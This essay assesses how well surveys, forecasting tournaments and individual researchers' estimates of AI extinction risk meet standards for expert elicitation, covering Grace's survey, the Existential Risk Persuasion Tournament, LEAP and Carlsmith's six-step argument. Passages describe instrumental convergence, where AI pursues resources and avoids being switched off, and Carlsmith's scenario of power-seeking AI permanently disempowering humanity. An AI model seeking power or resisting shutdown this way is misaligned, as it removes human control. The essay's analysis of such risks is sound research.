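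Several well-known researchers think the bias is real. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part because, he said, many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she usually does with requests for extra work from people she doesn't know. She suspects that those who reply are more junior.

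The article also points to the organisers' funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and regards AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

Some of these complaints are about the questions, and those are easier to check. Dietterich disliked having to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which many researchers doubt. But only the general question requires that assumption, and the medians for the three direct questions were the same or higher, so the assumption can't explain the 5%. The survey may also have put the idea of extinction into people's heads, which is harder to rule out. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any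 mention of extinction. If the order affected the answers, the two halves should differ, and someone could check the published data for that.

Grace has several replies to the complaint about who answered. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. It did link to earlier surveys and list the organisers' affiliations, but when she varied the logos and affiliations in 2022, she saw no systematic effect on response rates. (She adds that this was not a careful experiment.)

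About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Grace works out a worst case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people and another 5%, also unworried, skipped the extinction question. The median answer to that question would still be 5%.

By Grace's figures, around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, which would be roughly 500 people. Grace thinks this matters little, because they could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentioned extinction. But the survey would miss a sceptic who reads the questions and leaves without answering, as Dietterich did.

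Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry responded at 61% of the average rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. The gap for highly cited researchers supports Mitchell's suspicion. The abstract of the later journal version says that most groups responded at similar rates, which seems to understate these differences.

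These gaps don't clearly inflate the risk estimate. Industry and academia had the same 5% median, and respondents who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, so a sample with more of them might have had a higher median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys like this may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But comparing citations and employers can't show whether the researchers who didn't respond held different opinions.

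Grace says that funding for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that someone adjusted the results, but funders can still influence a field by choosing which surveys to pay for.

### People who had hardly thought about it

Grace's best reply is that respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment of 5%, the same as for everyone. Asked how much thought they had given the subject, these respondents chose either "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", or "a little", for people who had discussed it a few times.

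This is convincing evidence that worried activists didn't push the median up. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to spread alarm about it, and the median didn't drop when Grace left the activists out. She can't use the same method to recover the views of sceptics who refused to answer.

But the same result makes the 5% less useful to a regulator. Suppose a newspaper asked dentists whether a new filling material causes cancer, and those who had never read about it gave the same answer as the rest. Readers could be fairly sure that campaigners hadn't skewed the poll, but they would learn very little about the filling. EPA's task force wants experts with knowledge relevant to the question, and many of these respondents said they had hardly thought about it.

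A regulator might prefer to use only the respondents who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal". Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% for this group. Thinking about a question should improve the answer, but they note that people may also think about AI risk because they are already worried. The 9% may therefore reflect better-informed respondents, more anxious ones, or both. If respondents had written down their reasons, a reader could start to separate the two explanations.

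Researchers can also know how to build AI systems without knowing the arguments about their dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a smaller survey in which only 21% of AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as getting money and computing power and avoiding being switched off. It is central to many arguments that AI could kill everyone. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

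A survey that measures familiarity with AI risk and worry about it at the same time can't show which came first. People who fear AI may conclude that sceptics would worry more if they read more about the risks, but a sceptic could answer that people rarely study the vocabulary of a theory they find silly.

### What happens when worried people choose themselves

Other groups have given much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked participants for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, so it isn't strictly an estimate for AI. One participant put extinction below 10%, saw a significant chance of permanent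 disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another participant might count that future as a catastrophe, but the median combines their answers as if they meant the same thing.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher median from an audience at Harvard University, who answered an adapted version of Grace's plainest question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median among researchers. Slight differences in wording and format may explain part of the gap, as may more than two years of AI progress, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI wiping out humanity.

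The safety leaders probably know the arguments better than almost anyone who answered Grace's survey, but they chose their careers, and were invited, partly because they take the danger seriously. A regulator would want some of them on a panel, just as it would want the minority of engineers who distrust a dam, but their median doesn't represent the views of the whole field.

### Does the worry survey contradict the probability survey?

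In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake because it treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The criticism about variety is a little unfair to Grace's team, which published the spread of answers and reported that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

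In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 people who had published papers in AI and related fields to take an unpaid survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which is roughly the share of those invited who started the survey. Grace puts the rate at 4%, roughly the share whose responses were analysed after the team removed those that were incomplete or lacked consent. Grace's own survey had a much higher response rate by either measure, since 15% of the people invited entered at least one answer and 14% reached the last question.

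One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, allowing up to three categories each. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls this a clear corrective to media hype. Another 4% were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 1% were about people losing their agency to machines. Grace's respondents might have put some of those fears under "disempowerment", but the three categories together cover at most 8.4% of the answers.

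This doesn't conflict with a median of 5%. Every researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the greatest worry, if they all thought misinformation was nearly certain.

The two surveys had quite similar results on everyday worries. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. The results from O'Donovan and colleagues are good evidence against the claim that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But a regulator can't learn from them how likely extinction is, and Karanam says the answers' value was not in their predictive power.

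### How the survey does on elicitation

Grace's survey does worst on elicitation. A clairvoyant who saw humanity living comfortably under the direction of machines in 2300 would have to ask whether that counted as "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Only one of the three direct questions has a deadline, and none states what respondents should assume governments do in the meantime. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction and says some respondents wrote about other outcomes.

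The organisers had a clear rule, which was to choose people who had published at one of the six venues in 2022. This rule selects for skill in AI research, and Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. The organisers didn't train respondents in giving probabilities or test them with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Respondents did predict when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, several of them by 2028, so somebody could eventually score the group on those predictions.

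Respondents had no shared file of evidence. Some questions included a short argument, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", but this is far less than the briefing book EPA recommends. Few people could have read a briefing book in 16 minutes while also considering dozens of other things.

The survey does better on the written protocol. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and tested new questions in interviews with researchers and students. Using several wordings exposed the framing effects, which most surveys would have missed, but didn't remove them. The team also received impossible answers from 196 participants, who said that an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. An interviewer could have pointed out the mistake on the spot, but the organisers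 could only delete the answers afterwards.

### Openness and peer review

The survey is more transparent than many official elicitations would be. Grace and colleagues published the questions, a sample invitation and every respondent's anonymised answers. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a report in which Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the data and released code that lets anyone else do the same.

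Such checks are useful because the January 2024 preprint seems to contain a mistake. One table shows that 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The next table gives the same group's median as 5%. If the median was 5%, at most half of them can have given a higher number, so one of the tables must be wrong. Anyone with the raw answers should be able to find out which.

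A regulator who finds an answer of 80% will usually find no explanation for it, because only a random subset of respondents received open-ended follow-up questions. Dietterich complains in Scientific American that respondents don't have to justify their predictions, and he doubts that most of them are doing a careful risk analysis. The missing explanations matter most for the extreme answers, which had a large effect on the mean.

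The survey has also passed peer review, at least in part. Grace and colleagues published it in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research more than a year after the preprint. They had already collected the answers, so the reviewers could ask for changes to the analysis but not to the questions. An ethics committee at the University of Bonn approved the survey beforehand, but ethics committees mainly check how researchers treat participants.

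Grace points out in AI Impacts' FAQ that the same journal had already published the near-identical 2016 survey, so reviewers had essentially checked the method. This is only partly true of the extinction figures. For 2016, she lists a single median, from the general question about long-run outcomes. The direct questions about extinction and disempowerment seem to have first appeared in the 2022 survey, so the earlier reviewers wouldn't have seen the wording of the questions that produced the 5% and 10% medians.

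Readers of the article also can't tell whether the journal's reviewers included a specialist in elicitation, what the reviewers objected to or how the team replied. A regulator would mislead readers by writing "Peer-reviewed research puts the risk of extinction at 5%", because the reviewers only accepted a paper about what researchers said.

### Whom the respondents represent

Thousands of respondents in many countries gave answers from close to zero to very high, so the survey probably captures most of the range of opinion among people who publish on machine learning. It covers other kinds of knowledge poorly and would have left many rows of EFSA's grid of expertise empty. Mitchell notes in Scientific American that the organisers left out the main AI ethics conferences. They also didn't seek out virologists, military planners or experts on industrial accidents, although a forecast of how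 AI might kill people depends partly on what such people know.

The survey is better evidence of what machine learning researchers believe. It used a proper list of names, had a respectable response rate for its size, and included a serious attempt to find out who was missing. Its main weakness is the low response from industry, since companies build the most advanced systems. Because 85% of the researchers didn't respond, a regulator shouldn't put much weight on the difference between a median of 5% and one of 3%.

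More modestly, Grace also thinks the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. This is true even if none of the researchers who didn't reply are worried, because more than 1,500 published researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome on the scale of human extinction.

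## Do forecasting tournaments meet the conditions?

Unlike respondents to Grace's survey, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to argue for their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear war and other threats, debated them for months, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

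The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a Forecasting Research Institute post. Hadshar's summary of the AI results swaps these two numbers, but its own table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

### Four months of argument

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and after more debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. All participants could read a background file for each of the 59 questions.

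These files were much closer to EPA's briefing book than anything Grace's respondents saw. But the AI file listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%, so an expert with no firm view may have moved towards that number.

Each team wrote up the main arguments behind its members' forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for good write-ups. Hadshar's summary of the AI arguments makes the numbers easier to interpret. Forecasters with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Those with high estimates replied that an AI might need to succeed only once and could use many methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains.

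Because extinction meant a world population below 5,000, the argument about remote places is a good reason to give extinction a low probability. But it's no reason to doubt that AI could kill a billion people, and a regulator who could see only the probability wouldn't know that.

The question also left out what governments would do in the meantime. In their written arguments, some forecasters expected governments to regulate AI well enough to reduce the danger, while others expected them to fail.

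Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article about the tournament, that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome will arrive in time to prove them wrong.

Some participants thought the format was partly to blame. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and that by then they had forgotten most of the details.

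### The medians and what they hide

The organisers asked about two sizes of disaster. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
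| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

People usually quote the bottom right-hand figures, 0.38% and 3%. A regulator may care more about the smaller disaster, since the death of 800 million people would be reason enough to act. The medians for that disaster are several times higher. The experts' figures come from only about 30 people.

The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% doesn't show how widely the tournament's forecasts varied. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) analyses 163 answers on AI extinction by 2100 from participants of all kinds. Seven people answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Grilo reports annual risks, which we convert here to risks over the whole period. Without the zeros, the answers run from about 1 in 100 billion to about 92%. After dropping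 the lowest and highest 5%, they still run from about 1 in a million to 37%.

Grilo supposes that the people who wrote zero meant an astronomically low number. That's probably right, but the kind of interviewer EPA recommends would have asked them what they meant.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but it can't produce a score until the outcome is known. Waiting until 2100 to pay the winners was impractical, so for forecasts beyond 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

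*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method, in which an organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. In the paper's simplified example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if their answers match. They could all write zero and do no work. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the research, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, their best chance of matching is to do the research too.

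The paper also gives a mathematical version. A forecaster who submits the number f receives a benefit of

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here θ is the true answer, f̄ is the average of all the forecasts, α measures how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the burden of her effort. She loses more the further f is from the truth and from the average. She knows neither, so she does best by submitting an average of her best guesses at the two, weighted by α and π. Under the model's assumption that every forecaster has independent evidence that is correct on average, her best guess at what the others will say equals her best guess at the truth, so she should report it honestly.

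The assumption that forecasters don't share biases is doubtful for human extinction from AI. If all the forecasters have read the same mistaken book, they could all make the same error and still win the prize for matching one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues want to prevent shared biases by choosing forecasters with strong track records, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

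In June 2021, researchers tested the method by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for being closest to the truth and another group prizes for being closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of answers, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

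This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on ordinary questions. But the superforecasters on the panel were good at such questions, so predicting their answers was a reasonable way to get close to the truth. We don't know whether the people whose answers forecasters have to predict are any good at questions about AI extinction.

The tournament also used the method differently. According to Hadshar, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and their scores depended on those predictions. A participant could therefore give a careless forecast of extinction without lowering her score if she predicted the others' forecasts correctly.

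People with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. But the top fifth of experts was only five people, so this is weak evidence that the best forecasters were the least worried. The superforecasters also scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have already known each other's views.

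In the journal article, Karger and colleagues add that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the other participants were. This error would have lowered their reciprocal scores, but it doesn't show that they misjudged AI.

### One in 50 or one in 30 million

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates outside the tournament. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%.

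In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the organisers asked for the answer as "1 in X". They first showed ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Changing the format reduced the median by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The median for extinction from any cause fell by even more, from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

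Nothing about AI could explain such a drop, so most of these people can't have had a settled probability in mind. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. Asking for percentages may lead people to choose whole numbers between 1 and 99, and showing them a list that includes lightning strikes and future presidents may lead them to choose very small numbers.

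It's less clear whether the tournament's participants would have changed their answers as much. An employee of the institute, commenting under the announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among experts, who had mostly thought about the topic before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The results offer some support for this. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so answering in percentages didn't stop them from giving tiny numbers. A critic in the same discussion replied that an effect could be a thousand times weaker among superforecasters and still change their answers a thousandfold.

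The employee said his team had thought a lot about framing effects but hadn't spent much time on this one. Testing the questions on one person, the minimum EPA's task force recommends, wouldn't have revealed the effect, because it shows up only when people answer in both formats.

For numbers this small, a regulator should ask for a stricter test. The organisers could use both formats to ask similar experts about rare events whose frequency is known, and see which format gives more accurate answers. If experts put the lifetime risk of death by lightning at 1% in one format and at 1 in 200,000 in the other, the organisers would know which to use. Without such a test, a regulator has no good reason to think that the experts would also have answered about 3% in the other format.

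### What the first 38 answers showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how participants did on 38 shorter-range questions that resolved by mid-2025. The subjects included AI progress, weapons and climate technology.

Experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

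Both groups also underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Three other questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

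The participants overestimated progress on climate technology, so they weren't just pessimistic about technology in general. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

The typical participant also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the current trend.

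Accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-range risk. This is the most disappointing result for a regulator who wants to know whose extinction estimate to trust. The questions could have worked like seed questions, whose answers organisers use to decide how much weight to give each expert, but giving the accurate forecasters more weight would probably have changed the median long-range estimates very little. Thirty-eight questions are also far too few to show whether someone habitually inflates small probabilities.

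One could still argue that the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low because they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Hadshar reports a survey after the tournament that seems to support this. When superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour) would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

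But the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction and didn't mention AI as the cause. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The apparent rise may therefore come from asking a broader question. Some participants surely took the later question to be about AI, but nobody can tell how many.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

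### Who took part and who left

More than 500 people expressed interest in the tournament. Two analysts classified them by their publications and work history, a third person settled disagreements, and the organisers offered places to those they considered best qualified. Most published estimates have no such stated selection procedure. However, the organisers started with volunteers, whereas EFSA's grid starts with the kinds of knowledge that a question needs.

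About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Because people in that movement tend to worry about AI, the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may partly reflect who signed up. The organisers acknowledged in an appendix to their 2023 report that the experts couldn't be called representative of their fields. People who quote the 3% as what AI experts believe usually omit this caveat.

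By the end, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out, leaving 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement speculated that spending months on a forecasting tournament is a more unusual choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, and that the experts who joined were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. The organisers could test part of this by comparing the early answers of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed.

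The tournament does better at covering the range of informed views. Its panel's answers on AI extinction ran from zero to above 90%, so it included both the sceptics and the alarmed. A regulator could use it to learn what each side believes and why, as long as nobody treats the experts' median as representative of the profession.

### What the reviewers wanted changed

Outsiders have examined the tournament more publicly than most AI forecasts. The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the study in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The International Journal of Forecasting published a shorter version of the study in 2025. The Unjournal's review and the journal's both came after the tournament had ended, when it was too late to fix the questions.

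The Unjournal later had the AI model Claude compare the 2023 report with the journal article to see which of the evaluators' suggestions the researchers had followed. The resulting document, *Deep Analysis*, is unverified, so a regulator should treat it as a list of things to check.

According to the comparison, the researchers added a formal statement about data and a package for rerunning the analysis, as the evaluators had wanted. They also added a discussion of Delphi studies, which keep answers anonymous. Tournament participants weren't necessarily anonymous after the first stage. The researchers concede in the article that this decision "may have been a mistake", because people change their minds more easily when they haven't committed to a position in public.

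Claude found no changes in response to several other criticisms. The evaluators had questioned the choice of experts, the lack of training, the methods for eliciting probabilities of rare events, and how the researchers combined the answers. They had also asked whether the researchers adequately considered bias from dropouts, and the article has less about dropouts than the 2023 report did.

The evaluators also thought the published confidence intervals didn't properly capture the uncertainty. These intervals show how much the median might have varied with a different sample of similar people. They leave out how unsure each person was, so a narrow interval around 0.38% doesn't mean anyone knows the risk to within a fraction of a percentage point.

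Even where the article changed, The Unjournal's evaluations may not be the reason. Claude thought that the journal was already reviewing the paper when the evaluations came out, and that the journal's reviewers probably asked for similar things. The researchers had not published the written reply that EPA's task force would want.

### A broader panel with newer forecasts

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), avoids some of these problems. It started in June 2025 and surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. These more than 300 experts from four fields would fill far more of EFSA's grid than the 29 AI experts in the tournament.

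The panel members also explain their forecasts, and wrote 1.7 million words of reasons in the first three surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A regulator can separate the two only if experts give ranges as well as single numbers.

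A mistake in the early results shows why outsiders need to see the exact questions. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes every human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. But it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that this scenario was the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that rapid progress wouldn't happen might still have answered 10%, expecting a tenth of the panel to disagree. Readers of the announcement noticed the problem, and the institute corrected its report and its post in November 2025.

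The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same threshold as for the smaller disaster in the tournament, so we can compare the results. With rapid AI progress, the experts' median probability of catastrophe was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With slow progress, it was 2% by 2100.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for the same disaster by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The larger panel's overall estimate would presumably lie between 2% and 10%, so the panel seems less worried, even though AI had improved enormously in the meantime. The 2022 experts may have been unusually worried. But different people answered each time, and the later questions came with scenarios attached, so the comparison is only suggestive.

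Superforecasters and experts also agreed more closely on the new panel, at least about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. This doesn't settle the old dispute about extinction. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

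The new questions specify how fast AI improves, which the tournament's main questions left open, but they don't specify how governments respond. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Many experts probably assumed some government action when they estimated the risk of catastrophe, so an official can't use their answers as estimates of the risk if governments do nothing.

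## Do individual researchers' estimates meet the conditions, whether stated outright or worked out in steps?

In the surveys and the tournament, many people at least answered the same questions. Estimates like Hubinger's and Carlsmith's each come from one person, though Carlsmith showed the steps behind his.

### Five people's statements

Four of the statements below come from Hubinger's post and Scribner's round-up. The fifth comes from a post Carlsmith wrote in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic.

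| Person | Figure | Event | Deadline | Reason quoted | Stake in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Works at Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", undefined | None | "Gut feeling" | None mentioned |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None | None | Runs Anthropic |
| Yann LeCun | None, but far below the chance of nuclear holocaust | "Doom", undefined | None | None | Founded AMI Labs |
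| Joseph Carlsmith | "Double-digit" | AI destroys humanity's entire future | None | No developer has an adequate plan for controlling superintelligent AI | Anthropic job and equity, other AI-related shares |

LeCun's view is the hardest to use, because a regulator would first need the probability of a nuclear holocaust.

Carlsmith discloses far more than the others. He writes that his salary, his equity and being around like-minded colleagues could distort his views. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but not his other writing. He showed this post to its communications staff before publishing it.

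Such interests can push estimates up or down. The founder of an AI company may lose money if the public becomes frightened of AI, while someone who has devoted a career to preventing a catastrophe has some incentive to believe one is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in the AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

### What a lone statement is good for

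Hinton alone couldn't cover the range of informed views, however well informed he is. Nobody gave these five people a common question, a shared file of evidence or an interviewer to check what they meant, and outside reviewers would have no method to examine. An individual can meet at most part of the transparency condition, by publishing their reasons and interests as Carlsmith did.

A researcher's eminence, which EFSA treats as a poor sign of expertise, is no substitute for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would believe them if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence, and they should also ask Hubinger for the evidence behind his estimate.

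Several separate statements don't make a panel either. Two days after Hubinger's post, the BBC asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%. He answered that 10% was not unreasonable, and that the risk is very hard to estimate because people have never made anything that might be cleverer than they are. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), a Chinese news report by 董, describes this exchange, but its summary gives Hinton's estimate as over 10%. The BBC's question already contained Hubinger's number and deadline, so Hinton's answer is hardly a second independent estimate.

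*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano gave no number, and people might survive a loss of control. At least two of Hubinger, Hinton and Christiano did not work out a 10% chance of extinction, so they can't be counted as three experts who each reached that estimate.

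A lone statement can still give other people a reason to study the risk, even if it doesn't give them a number for it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes how this happened to him. Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow mathematician, had just received a Fields Medal when he announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He later invited Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and then started reading. He found that people who had thought properly about the subject had answered his old objections long ago, but he is still far too uncertain to recommend a position.

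Insiders may also know things that outsiders don't. According to 董, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, points out that scientists at AI companies often notice dangers months before the public can use a model. If Hubinger's 10% rests partly on something he has seen at work, the regulator should ask what he saw, because that information might support a rule even if the 10% could not.

### Carlsmith's six steps

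*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits one route to catastrophe into six steps and gives a probability and reasons for each. Carlsmith was then working for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to investigate the beliefs behind its own grants. He set the deadline at 2070 partly because many of his readers would live to see whether he was right.

The argument concerns AI systems, called "strategic systems" in the table, that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people.

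| Step, by 2070 | Probability, if the earlier steps happen | Carlsmith's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building strategic systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | His own forecast, informed by colleagues' research and expert opinion |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning is useful for many tasks, though collections of narrow systems might do instead |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Developers select for good behaviour without directly controlling the goals behind it, but testing may expose many problems |
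| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Careless developers will go ahead and put pressure on the rest, though earlier accidents may prompt action |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | $1 trillion is about six Hurricane Katrinas, a long way from total defeat |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He hasn't thought about this step very much |

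Because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, we can multiply them:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

= 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The vertical bar means "given". The result is about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't quite fit the steps.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. He doesn't seem to have published new numbers for the steps, so the new figure is less transparent than the old one. Someone who treated the first two steps as certain and kept his earlier numbers for the rest would get 9.9%, without becoming more pessimistic about what the systems would do.

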